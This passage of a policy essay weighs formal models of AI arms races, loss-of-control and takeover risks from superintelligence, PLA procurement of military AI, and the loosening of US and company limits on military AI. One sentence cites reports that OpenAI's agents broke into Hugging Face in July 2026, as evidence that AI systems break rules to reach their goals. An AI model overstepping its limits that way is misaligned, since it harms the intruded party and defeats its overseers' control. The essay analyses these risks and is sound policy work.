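### More teams and more information

Extra competitors usually make the race more dangerous. When teams know each other's capabilities, enmity is 1 and the largest possible lead is 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give an average disaster risk of 42 per cent for two teams and 67 per cent for five. The risk rises because the best two of five teams are likely to be closer in capability.

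Teams have the strongest reason to cut corners when they can see that they are close in capability. If each of the two teams knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 42 to 33 per cent. If neither knows even that, the risk is zero, because the small chance that cutting corners would change the result does not justify the extra danger. A laboratory could be in this position if it knew its own staff and budget but did not know how hard the problem was.

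Both findings have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability, adding competitors can reduce the risk, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. When enmity is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own.

This result depends on how the race works, so it is not a general argument against spying on a rival. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) points out that a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety, while one that discovers it is far behind may give up. In the paper's own model, openness is usually safer than private knowledge, except when a small lead in performance almost settles the race. The missile gap, when Washington overestimated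 its rival, is closer to this paper's account.

### When safer technology does not lower the risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) models two competing states that learn about a technology over time. At each stage, a state can wait until it understands the technology better, deploy a weaker version that it understands fairly well, or deploy the strongest version it can build. The strongest version gives a state the best chance of winning but is also the most likely to cause a disaster that harms both sides.

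Research that makes the strongest version of a technology safer can make the race more dangerous, because a state that was holding back may decide that the technology is now safe enough to use. Economists call this risk compensation, and the usual example is a driver who goes faster because the car has better brakes.

In a draft from November 2022, Stafford and colleagues give an example in which enmity is low and one state starts ahead. If the strongest version of the technology carries a risk of disaster above about 20 per cent each time a state uses it, both states hold back at first, and they use only a weaker version if the laggard catches up. Below about 17 per cent, both use the strongest version straight away. The example's settings imply that the race has about a 4 per cent chance of ending in disaster when the strongest version carries a 22 per cent risk. If engineers reduce that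 risk to 16 per cent, the chance of disaster rises to about 17 per cent.

Safety improvements beyond that point reduce the overall danger. Safety research is also less likely to backfire when enmity is high, because hostile states would deploy the technology anyway. So the result doesn't justify neglecting the safety of American or Chinese weapons already in use. It applies better to weapons that armed forces have so far held back, such as fully autonomous ones, because a partial improvement might persuade a government to field them while they are still dangerous.

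In the same model, unlike the simpler one, a lead does not always make the race safer. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, the danger is greatest when the laggard is behind but still within reach. It can then win only by deploying a system it does not yet understand, and the leader may rush to finish first. If the laggard catches up, it can reach the same performance more safely, and the risk falls. If it is hopelessly far behind, it tends not to take that risk.

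### Racing to superintelligence

These models assume a prize for winning, and *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines what that prize would imply. Advocates of a race to superintelligence believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. The paper argues that, if the advocates are right, racing is extremely dangerous even for the leading state.

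If superintelligence could disable a nuclear deterrent, China would have reason to see an American project as a threat to its survival and to attack the data centres before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States could avoid such an attack in only three ways. China might not understand what was at stake, but then the United States would have no rival to race against. The project might stay secret, but that would be hard given the electricity, equipment and people it would need. Or China might hold off because it thought it could still win, but then the race would be close and the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

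The other two dangers follow from the same assumption. A system that could defeat any army would be a mortal threat to its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China, which could undermine the democracy the system was meant to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that expects its rival to hold back will do the same, because it then gets 10 rather than 2. If the payoff for racing alone were 12 instead of 2, the race would be a prisoner's dilemma, and each state would do better by racing even if it trusted its rival to hold back.

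The disagreement with advocates is therefore about how good it would be to win alone. Katzke and Futerman assign this outcome a low value because they count war, loss of control and the end of democracy against it. An advocate who thinks these risks are small would assign it a higher value. Katzke and Futerman also concede that a state may race despite a risk to humanity. In their example, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. A government that cares only about national survival would race.

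*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to pause or race. A winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The paper's formulas give two thresholds for equal rivals in a winner-takes-all contest, using the lower of its two settings for uncertainty. A state will match a rival's pause if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. It will pause while its rival races only if that ratio is at least about 9. Between the two thresholds, each state's choice depends on whether it believes the other will pause.

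The preprint also describes a case that should worry supporters of a pause, in which the leader stops because it fears catastrophe while the laggard keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. Its 15 per cent figure comes from surveys of AI researchers, which are a weak basis for it. The preprint also treats each state as a single actor, with no elections or internal rivalries. Two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

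### The triple risk

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) is the most recent statement of the case against racing. It has no formal model. The three risks are that the United States is overtaken, that the race starts a war, and that humans lose control of AI altogether.

The first risk is that the United States may not win, since at most one side can. By itself this is a weak argument against racing, because a state that stays out can also be overtaken. It is stronger when combined with the paper's claim that China does not yet seem to be racing towards superintelligence, at least in public, and might start if Washington convinces it that a race is on. This directly challenges the response premise. It bears less on the rival premise as the Pentagon understands it, because China could be putting AI into its weapons as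 fast as it can without having any interest in superintelligence.

On war, Rendall and colleagues are more cautious than Katzke and Futerman. They doubt that a government would attack a nuclear power over research that looks harmless and may seem like science fiction. They worry more about a crisis that starts for other reasons, perhaps over Taiwan. Automation would leave less time for decisions. Neither side could count the other's AI as it counts missiles, so both might expect to win. If one side's AI then seemed to be improving itself very quickly, the other might risk nuclear war to stop it, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

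The argument about control is closest to the formal models. Building powerful AI is faster without regard for safety, so a race leaves safety research with less time, money and staff. A race also encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety. If several states are trying to build powerful AI, the least careful may decide the outcome for everyone. The paper cites the reports on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 as evidence that current systems already break rules to achieve their goals.

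Rendall and colleagues grant that nobody knows how likely a misaligned superintelligence is, but they argue that the possible loss is large enough to justify precautions. They prefer safety research to a ban. No state gains if its rival loses control of an AI, so a country that finds a way to align one has a reason to share it. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

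### How well the models fit military AI

In most of these models, a disaster harms both sides, but many military failures, such as a drone's navigation failing or a planning tool sending fuel to the wrong base, mainly harm the side that fielded the system. Its commanders therefore have a selfish reason to test the system first. This is a serious objection to applying the models to the Pentagon and a good argument for trusting armed forces to look after their own interests.

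However, the incentive to test is weaker than it looks. In an extension to the 2022 draft, Stafford and colleagues assumed that each failure harms only the state that caused it. The main results still held, because the fear of losing pushes both sides into risks they would otherwise avoid. They mention that aviation accidents killed more than 15,000 people on American soil as the US military switched rapidly from biplanes to jets in the Second World War. A defender of the risk premise could reply that winning the war justified these deaths.

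The models do not include civilians. When a targeting system mistakes a school for a barracks, civilians bear most of the harm. The attacker suffers only through legal consequences, public anger and the loss of allies, so its selfish reason to test the system is weakest for errors like this.

The race models fit best where one side's error can hurt both. An AI that analyses intelligence might wrongly predict an attack and recommend striking first. Battle-management systems on opposing sides could react to each other faster than their commanders can follow. A government can lose control of a cyber weapon, and criminals have already stolen and used some that the US government developed. Training a frontier model that might escape human control poses the same kind of risk, whatever the military wants it for. The race models hardly fit supply, maintenance and office work, which are among the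 uses where faster adoption is easiest to defend.

In the models, the race also ends when one side wins, but most military adoption has no such end. An army that fields a better target-recognition tool in March may lose its advantage by September. With less at stake in each round, each side has less reason to accept a serious risk of disaster, though the risks from rushing in every round could still add up.

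*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that every bit of safety slows a team down, so it cannot show whether tests really delay military programmes. In its model, the risk of disaster falls towards zero when differences in capability are large compared with what a team can gain by skipping precautions. If funding and procurement cause most of the Pentagon's delays, as the history of the F-35 suggests, then cutting tests would save little time, and a well-informed competitor would have little reason to do it. But an official who wrongly thinks that testing is the main cause of delay will cut it anyway.

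### What a lead could buy

The same equation that predicts corner-cutting also gives a reason to stay ahead. With enmity of 1, raising the lead from 0.2 to 0.5 cuts the risk of disaster from 80 to 50 per cent. American controls on chip exports are meant to slow China, and on this reasoning they give the United States more time for safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a 2024 essay that Rendall and colleagues quote that the United States should compete hard so that it could later "cash in" part of its lead and spend the time on alignment. This is the best safety argument for racing, because someone who takes the danger of AI seriously can accept it.

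A lead improves safety only if the leader wants to use it for safety. In the model the leader always does, because it gains nothing from winning by a larger margin. A real leader can use that time to build a stronger system, win customers or get further ahead. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would choose safety, because it has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned. Hegseth's January strategy raises a similar problem for weapons. If military AI is a race for the foreseeable future, it is hard to say when the Pentagon would be far enough ahead to slow down.

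In a race with several teams, the lead that matters is the one over the second-place team. If all the frontier models are American, the leading American laboratory's closest rival is another American laboratory, and export controls on China do nothing to widen the gap between them. The US government could solve this by making all the American laboratories slow down together, but that would take the kind of regulation that people often use the race argument to oppose. The Pentagon, by contrast, has no domestic rival when it decides how long to test a weapon.

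Chip controls could reduce safety even if they widen the American lead, because China may resent them. Suppose they raise the lead from 0.2 to 0.3, but Chinese resentment raises enmity from 0.5 to 1. The safety level that the leader can maintain then falls from 0.4 to 0.3. *Safety Not Guaranteed* also describes the risk that controls leave China frustrated but still capable. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) consider a bargain in which the leader shares other discoveries if the laggard agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. When the prize is large, this works only if the lead is neither too small nor too large.

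Finally, the lead has to last, and the leader has to know that it exists. Spies who stole a model's trained parameters could wipe out a lead of many months in a day, and a government that overestimates its rival will not feel able to slow down. Even a government that knows it is ahead may not slow down. Fear of a German atomic bomb was the original reason for the Manhattan Project's haste, but the project carried on at full speed after an Allied intelligence mission in Europe found in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near having one. The war with Japan gave it another reason to continue, and only one of its scientists, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left because the German threat had gone.

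## 2020 to 2026: what Chinese military records show

Researchers outside China cannot inspect the PLA's laboratories and papers as the Allied mission that found no German atomic bomb in 1944 could inspect Germany's. They instead study the PLA's procurement notices to judge how far it has got with AI. A request for proposals describes what a unit wants and invites companies to bid. A later award notice gives the winner's name and usually the price. These notices are the best public evidence for testing the military side of the rival premise.

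### The contracts of 2020

In October 2021 Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy published *Harnessed Lightning*, an early study of Chinese military procurement records, for CSET. They worked from more than 66,000 records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies released in 2020, and analysed 343 contracts for AI-related equipment. Only about 1.9 per cent of the public contracts that the PLA awarded between April and November that year involved AI or autonomy.

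The PLA seemed most interested in AI for analysing intelligence, predicting when equipment would need maintenance, information warfare, and helping unmanned vehicles navigate and recognise targets. CSET also found that some PLA officers had serious reservations about developing autonomous weapons, while laboratories tied to the PLA were working on target recognition and fire control that such weapons could use.

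The study estimated that the PLA probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly as much as the American armed forces. That comparison depends heavily on what counts as AI. Scharre used a Bloomberg Government estimate that put American spending on AI research and development alone at $5 billion in the 2020 financial year, about three times the study's figure.

### Who sells AI to the PLA

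The next CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), examined the suppliers. The researchers used keyword searches and a language model to find 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They used a broad definition of "AI-related" that included drones, virtual-reality equipment and logistics systems as well as language models. In all, 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. The researchers then looked up the websites and business registrations of the 338 that had won two or more.

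| Type of supplier | Organisations with two or more contracts | Total value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Companies that declare no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

Companies with no declared state ownership made up 72 per cent of these repeat winners and won the most contracts of the three groups, but state-owned companies received about 63 per cent of the money. Among the state-owned companies, China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, which makes radars and command systems, won the most contracts, with 90. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes won 92. The PLA is buying from many civilian firms, but mostly in small amounts.

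Some of those firms do serious military work. iFlytek Digital, an offshoot of a company that helped build speech-recognition systems for state surveillance, won 20 contracts, including one for a translation system and one for a decision-support system. Sichuan Tengden, founded in 2016, sold the PLA's Rocket Force the TB-001, an armed drone that has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. The sale was one of the first known cases of a private company supplying the PLA with a complete weapon system.

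Civilian universities also won contracts. East China Normal University, which an Australian register of Chinese universities with defence links rated "low risk", won five, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings.

This is what military-civil fusion looks like in practice, although McFaul and colleagues could not tell whether the policy caused it. Two-thirds of the companies without declared state ownership were founded after 2010, when China's technology industry was growing fast anyway. The classification also relies on what companies declare about their own ownership, and some of them almost certainly have hidden ties to the state. For example, iFlytek sold its shares in iFlytek Digital in 2021, but the new owners included iFlytek executives.

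The wide range of suppliers is a practical problem for Washington because most of the companies and universities in the study face no American sanctions. Similarly, *Harnessed Lightning* found in 2020 that only 8 per cent of the 273 suppliers it identified were on American sanctions or export-control lists.

The 2,090 notices that gave a price add up to only $535.5 million over two years, while China's military budget is several hundred billion dollars a year. If the 767 contracts without a listed price were of average size, the total would be about $730 million, or less than $370 million a year. That is under a quarter of the $1.6 billion that CSET, in 2021, estimated for 2020. Either that estimate was too high or, more likely, the public notices leave out most of what the PLA spends on AI. McFaul and colleagues expected a large shortfall because they had no classified contracts, and they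 were also missing some notices from the first four months of 2023.

Because of that gap, the fairest way to measure growth is to compare May to December 2023 with the same months of 2024. The number of notices rose 20 per cent, from 1,039 to 1,249 (the study gives 16 per cent, which does not match its counts). Their total value rose 12.5 per cent. This is steady growth, but it does not look like a crash programme, at least in the part of PLA spending that outsiders can see.

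### What the PLA asks for

Requests for proposals contain more technical detail than award notices. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They translated the requests with a language model, read a large subset themselves, and consulted the Chinese text when they analysed a request. They concentrated on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence, surveillance and targeting, and left most requests for robots, vehicles and chips to later studies.

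Many of the requests are for tools that help commanders make decisions. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Other units wanted software that would read news and social media and predict unrest or political crises abroad. The PLA has a particular reason to want such tools, given the weaknesses its own newspapers report in its officers.

The targeting requests mostly concern finding, identifying and tracking targets. Several units asked for AI that could recognise submarines from sonar recordings or combine data from many sensors to follow ships at sea. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA wants to weaken American advantages, especially in submarines and satellites. Fewer requests were for software to assess damage after a strike.

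Some requests were for tools to use in what the PLA calls cognitive operations, which aim to shape what an enemy believes. One described a deepfake system that would collect video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages, then swap faces and generate false scenes with sound. Another was for software to detect deepfakes. A request for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet shows that the PLA wants these tools for domestic targets as well as foreign enemies.

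Much of the list is more ordinary, and an American base commander might ask for many of the same things. Units wanted weather forecasts for ships, translation from Ukrainian, number-plate readers and face recognition at the gates of their bases. One security system was to include more than 1,000 cameras, over 250 drones and more than 130 pairs of translation glasses.

Most requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapon system. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the PLA is experimenting. It can try many cheap prototypes without expecting each one to succeed, and small, quick jobs are easier for commercial companies that have never worked with the military. This is good evidence in favor of faster American procurement, because an army that can order, test and drop a tool within half a year will learn quickly.

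However, a six-month deadline for a software prototype is not comparable to the decades the Pentagon spends on a fighter aircraft. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, also tries to award prototype contracts within a few months. Cheap experiments are compatible with careful testing, since a prototype that fails in a trial does little harm. The danger comes if a unit later puts the prototype into service without checking whether it is ready.

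The study's limits make it hard to use as a ranking of Chinese priorities. Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by category, because many were too vague or covered several tasks. The Chinese word for "target" can also mean any object that a sensor should detect, and some requests for an "algorithm" to track satellites may have involved no AI. The researchers tended to include doubtful cases. Other scholars cannot easily check these choices, because the requests are no longer online and CSET withheld citations to individual documents.

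The two CSET datasets, of 9,000 requests and 2,857 awards, also can't be used to calculate what share of requests led to contracts, because the PLA may have awarded many contracts without publishing a notice.

### DeepSeek and Nvidia

Most of the requests in the wish list date from before January 2025, when DeepSeek became famous. DeepSeek is a Chinese company that releases open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In October 2025, Reuters reported that it had seen a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen, a rival family of models from Alibaba. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, found that tenders mentioning DeepSeek became more frequent during 2025.

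Tenders probably understate how much the PLA uses these models, because a unit can download one without buying anything. They also show little about how important that use is, since the same model can summarise documents or help plan an attack. Reuters reported that researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours. Those figures measure the system's speed, not the accuracy of its assessments.

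The PLA's interest in American chips is better documented. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) describes how WireScreen, a software platform, analysed six years of PLA procurement records. Wu (2026) reports on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk that records from 2019 to 2025 show PLA-linked units repeatedly seeking Nvidia's advanced A100, H100, H800 and H200 chips for cybersecurity, nuclear simulation and AI development. Northwestern Polytechnical University, a defence university under American sanctions, recently obtained H200 chips and rented computing power. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that China's military does not rely on his company's chips.

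In April 2026, CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* presented evidence from PLA procurement documents. On 18 November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, concluded in its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* that the PLA was seeking advanced Nvidia chips. The commission relied on CSET's analysis for this, according to an Arabic-language account by SANA, Syria's state news agency, so its finding adds little independent confirmation.

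The commission also judged that Chinese processors still lag behind American ones, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026). It attributed the large gap in computing power mainly to American export controls and said Chinese companies had rented Nvidia chips in third countries such as Malaysia, UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* reported.

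Chinese military units that keep asking for restricted foreign chips are plainly serious about AI, which supports one part of the rival premise. But they also have a supply problem, which makes it less likely that they are about to overtake the United States. The severity of this problem depends on the task. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but a unit can run a finished model on a few, and a drone that recognises vehicles needs only a small onboard processor.

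### Doubts inside the PLA

Chinese military writers are less confident than American speeches about China suggest. Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare for CSET, and found defence experts who worried about the PLA's data, networks and methods of testing AI, and about whether its officers would trust the results.

Data is the most basic of these problems. An image-recognition system needs thousands of examples of what it must recognise, and the PLA has fought no major war since 1979. In a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul argued that the PLA lacks many of the datasets it needs, such as classified pictures of military equipment and recordings of different radars' signals, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. The review commission found that Chinese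 researchers also think a shortage of varied, realistic data is holding back unmanned systems. SANA reports that Russia's experience with drones in Ukraine could fill part of the gap.

A command system depends on the reports that reach it, and an enemy will jam the networks that carry them. Poor testing makes the trust problem worse, because an officer who does not know when a system fails may ignore it when it is right or follow it when it is wrong.

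These articles are useful because the people who wrote them had little reason to invent weaknesses in the PLA. But a researcher who wants funding has a reason to describe a problem as urgent, and American officers write similar complaints about their own forces. The doubts show that the PLA faces real obstacles, but the Pentagon may be no closer to solving them.

The contracts also complicate the race argument's claim that competitors are careless with military AI. The White House memorandum of June 2026 asserted that competitors were deploying it with little regard for human oversight, and NSCAI had earlier found little evidence of rigorous Chinese testing. But some of the contracts that McFaul and colleagues collected are for testing. Beijing Jiaotong University won one to build software that measures uncertainty in a learning system, and an environment for verifying it. Tsinghua University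 won another to generate virtual targets for drones, which could help the PLA find out when the drones' targeting fails. A few contracts cannot show that Chinese testing is good, and testing is different from human oversight. Still, they are better evidence than the drone advertisement that NSCAI cited, and they suggest that the PLA is putting some effort into testing.

The more worrying possibility is that the PLA will rely on AI because it distrusts its own personnel. In the *Foreign Affairs* article, Bresnick and his co-authors warned that the PLA might substitute decision systems for experienced officers and so misread American signals in a crisis. Such an error would endanger both countries, so Washington has a reason to want Chinese military AI to be well tested, even though better testing would also make the PLA stronger.

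### The purges

Xi Jinping has removed many senior officers since 2023, including some of his top generals in early 2026, as the review commission's *China Bulletin* of February 2026 noted. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the purge had reached operational commanders by April, though American defence intelligence thought the military build-up was continuing. In November, the commission found that the purges had concentrated military authority more than at any time since Mao Zedong, but that the PLA was still making steady progress towards being ready to invade Taiwan by 2027 (Gertz, *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns*).

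None of this evidence measures how the purges affect the military's use of AI. They could help or hinder it. A leader who distrusts his generals may want software that lets him see and control more from Beijing, and new commanders with less experience may rely on it more. But they may also be afraid to report that a favoured system does not work, which would lead the leadership to overestimate its own strength.

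Anti-corruption investigations also targeted military procurement. Li Shangfu ran the PLA's equipment department from 2017 to 2022 before he became defence minister, and in 2024 the Communist Party expelled him for bribery. Corruption makes contract records harder to interpret, because a unit may have paid for equipment that is overpriced, unfinished or useless.

### From a contract to a working system

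Even an honest contract is several steps from a fielded capability. Suppose a naval unit asks for software to recognise submarines by their sound. A company has to build software that works on noisy recordings from the open sea as well as on its own data. The PLA must then connect it to sonars and command networks, train crews to use it and keep updating it as submarines change. The project alters the military balance only after the PLA has done this across many ships. Probasco and colleagues state that the requests do not show which proposals produced working systems or which of those the PLA adopted.

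Outsiders know that the PLA fielded the TB-001 drone because they have seen it flying near Japan and Taiwan, but they have far less to observe when the PLA fields software.

Secrecy adds uncertainty in both directions. The PLA published these notices partly to attract companies it had not worked with before, so its most sensitive projects may go to state-owned firms under classified contracts. In the Second World War, the US Navy did not understand the range of Japan's Type 93 torpedo until 1943, after it had sunk several American ships. Secrecy can also hide weakness, as the missile gap showed. Outsiders cannot tell whether a secret project has failed or succeeded, so missing records should make analysts less certain but should not raise or lower their estimate of the PLA's strength.

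### Effort, speed and performance

The rival premise is strongest as a claim about effort alone. The contracts, requests and search for chips come from different kinds of record and cover most of what an army does. The Pentagon's annual report on the PLA, released on 23 December 2025, also describes a growing reliance on AI, according to FDD's *China's Rapid Military Build-Up Highlighted in New Report* (2025). Only a very selective reading of this evidence would suggest that China is not trying to gain a military advantage from AI.

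Speed is harder to judge, because the notices show how fast the PLA orders prototypes but not how fast it fields them. California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military* relates that, according to the same Pentagon report, China was investing in AI through 2024 while still developing the concepts and capabilities for intelligentized warfare. That was more than seven years after Xi made intelligentization an official aim. The pace may have picked up since then, but an American who wants to cut safety tests to keep up with Chinese fielding would need evidence of that fielding, which short deadlines for experiments don't provide.

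According to The Decoder, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul also describe a cycle in which American and Chinese experiments spur each other on, and note that some PLA projects resemble Pentagon programmes. If they are right, some of the Chinese speed that alarms Washington is a reaction to American speed. This counts against the response premise, though the resemblance does not prove that one programme caused the other.

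There is very little public evidence on performance. The closest is the review commission's account of PLA exercises in 2026, which SANA summarises. In the exercises, crewed and uncrewed systems worked together, AI recognised targets and divided them among weapons, and software advised commanders. China also displayed Atlas, an AI-supported drone swarm, and the Jiutian, a large aircraft that releases small drones. The exercises and displays are stronger evidence than a tender because the equipment exists and troops have handled at least some of it.

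An exercise does not show how often the software picked the wrong target, how much of the event was scripted, or what would have happened if someone had jammed the links between the drones. No public record gives an error rate for a Chinese targeting system under those conditions. The PLA's commanders may not know the rate either, because China has not fought a major war in nearly half a century.

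## 2022 to 2025: limits on military AI are written and then loosened

The Pentagon publishes most of its rules on military AI, so outsiders can follow changes in them far more easily than changes in the PLA's. Between 2022 and 2024 the US government added to these rules, while several leading AI companies still banned or avoided military work. By the end of 2025 those companies had opened their models to the armed forces, and the Pentagon had cut the staff of its operational testing office by about half. Officials and executives often cited China as the reason for such changes. In some important cases they gave other reasons, so judging the influence of the race argument requires some inference.

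### New rules, and competition as a reason for them

In June 2022 the Pentagon published a strategy for responsible AI, which assigned its offices tasks such as building a framework for testing AI and training staff to use it. The strategy also appealed to competition, warning that the armed forces could not keep their "competitive advantage" without becoming "AI-ready", as Bowne notes in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (2023).

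In February 2023 American diplomats presented a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy at a summit in The Hague. States that endorse it pledge to test military AI rigorously for well-defined uses, train its operators, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not. The declaration is not legally binding, and for the United States it mostly restated existing Pentagon policy. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States left that out of the final text in November 2023.

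In March 2023 an open letter signed by Elon Musk and many AI researchers asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer, rejected the idea in May. "Not at the Department of Defense, not the intelligence community," he told a conference in St. Louis. He argued that a pause risked handing dominance in AI to China or Russia, as Demarest reported in *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says* (2023). The letter was about training models larger than GPT-4, which the Pentagon was not doing, so it did not really ask the Pentagon to stop anything. Sherman also said that the United States would apply AI more responsibly than its rivals, and he did not use competition with China to argue for weaker rules.

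The most detailed limits came on 24 October 2024, in a framework published with President Biden's national security memorandum on AI. Agencies could not use AI to remove a human from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. They also could not use it to estimate civilian casualties before a strike, unless the system had passed rigorous tests for that purpose and trained staff oversaw the result. Other prohibitions protected civil liberties. For example, agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to infer a person's religion from biometric data alone.

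The framework left autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09 rather than banning them. It also let an agency's chief AI officer waive some required safeguards for other high-impact uses if those safeguards would seriously impede critical operations. Within those limits, the memorandum called for faster adoption and warned that the United States risked "losing ground to strategic competitors". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, argued that clear rules would speed adoption because officials hold back when they are unsure what they are allowed to do.

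That is the opposite of the cost premise. It is plausible for an official deciding whether to try a new tool, but less so for a programme that has to wait months for a test range. Agencies had only three months to apply the framework before Donald Trump took office, which was too little time to find out whether Sullivan was right.

### Replicator

On 28 August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a programme to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous drones within 18 to 24 months. She said the drones were meant to overcome China's "biggest advantage, which is mass", meaning its larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. They would be cheap enough to lose in large numbers, so an invading fleet would have to use up expensive missiles on them or let them through.

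The Pentagon planned to spend about $1 billion on Replicator over two years. Hicks said the programme would follow the Pentagon's existing policies on autonomy, and she hoped to save time through senior attention, quicker contracts and money moved from other budgets. Replicator was therefore a fairly clean test of whether the Pentagon could move faster without a safety trade-off.

It fell well short, with press reports putting the number of drones delivered by the August 2025 deadline in the hundreds. According to those reports, some of the drones were unreliable, others were too expensive or too slow to build in quantity, and the Pentagon had trouble finding software that could control drones from different makers together. Safety reviews were not among the main causes reported. More testing might even have helped, since it can reveal that a drone is unreliable before the Pentagon orders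 it in bulk.

Replicator's defenders can fairly say that hundreds of drones in two years is still quick for an organisation that took 25 years over the F-35. That speed is evidence that the Pentagon can go faster with its safeguards in place. In late 2025 the Pentagon moved Replicator's work to a new group within its special operations command.

### How four companies changed their policies

Four leading developers began allowing more military work between January 2024 and February 2025. They gave different reasons, and only one named China when it announced the change.

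| Company and date | What changed | Reason the company gave | Did it name China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | Removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses but kept a ban on developing weapons | There were "national security use cases that align with our mission" | No |
| Meta, 4 November 2024 | Let US defence agencies and contractors use its Llama models, which its terms otherwise barred from military use | American open models should "excel and succeed over models from China and elsewhere" | Yes |
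| Anthropic, 7 November 2024 | Offered its Claude models to US intelligence and defence agencies through Palantir and Amazon | To bring "responsible AI solutions to U.S. classified environments" | No |
| Google, 4 February 2025 | Removed its 2018 pledges on weapons and surveillance | "Democracies should lead in AI development" | No |

Meta's decision to lift its restriction on military use for American agencies is the best example in support of the race argument. On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at PLA institutions, had built a military chatbot on an early version of Llama. Meta's terms already forbade this, but Llama is an open-weight model, and Meta could not take it back once people had downloaded it. The restriction therefore limited American agencies that respected the licence but did not stop the Chinese researchers who ignored it, so lifting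 it for the Americans gave up little protection against the PLA. This reasoning is much weaker for companies that run their models on their own servers, because they can refuse a customer or cut one off.

OpenAI first explained the change without reference to China, saying that it was already working on cybersecurity with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that people had thought the old ban ruled such projects out. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons company, to improve defences against drones, and this time the two companies described an accelerating race between the United States and China. On the same day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Fox Business that "this technology is going to be used by our adversaries". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article about the use of race talk against regulation, quotes the interview.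 In under a year OpenAI had gone from banning all military uses to helping with a weapon system, which it justified by saying the system's purpose was defensive.

Anthropic's announcement was mostly about helping officials analyse large amounts of data. The company kept restrictions on weapons and domestic surveillance, which led to a dispute with the Pentagon in 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Senate in 2023 that stopping American development would only hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values", as Abiri reports. In a January 2025 essay, he argued that democracies needed better models than China's to prevail. Concern about China therefore probably influenced the company's decision to work with defence agencies, but the company did not give it as the reason.

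James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, two senior Google executives, wrote of a "global competition" for leadership in AI in which democracies should be ahead. They did not name China, but most readers would take them to mean it. Google's change was also larger than Meta's or Anthropic's, because it dropped its whole list of applications it would not pursue instead of making an exception for particular customers. Google replaced the list with a promise of human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law. Employees and journalists could use the old list to tell when Google had broken its word, which is much harder to do with the new text.

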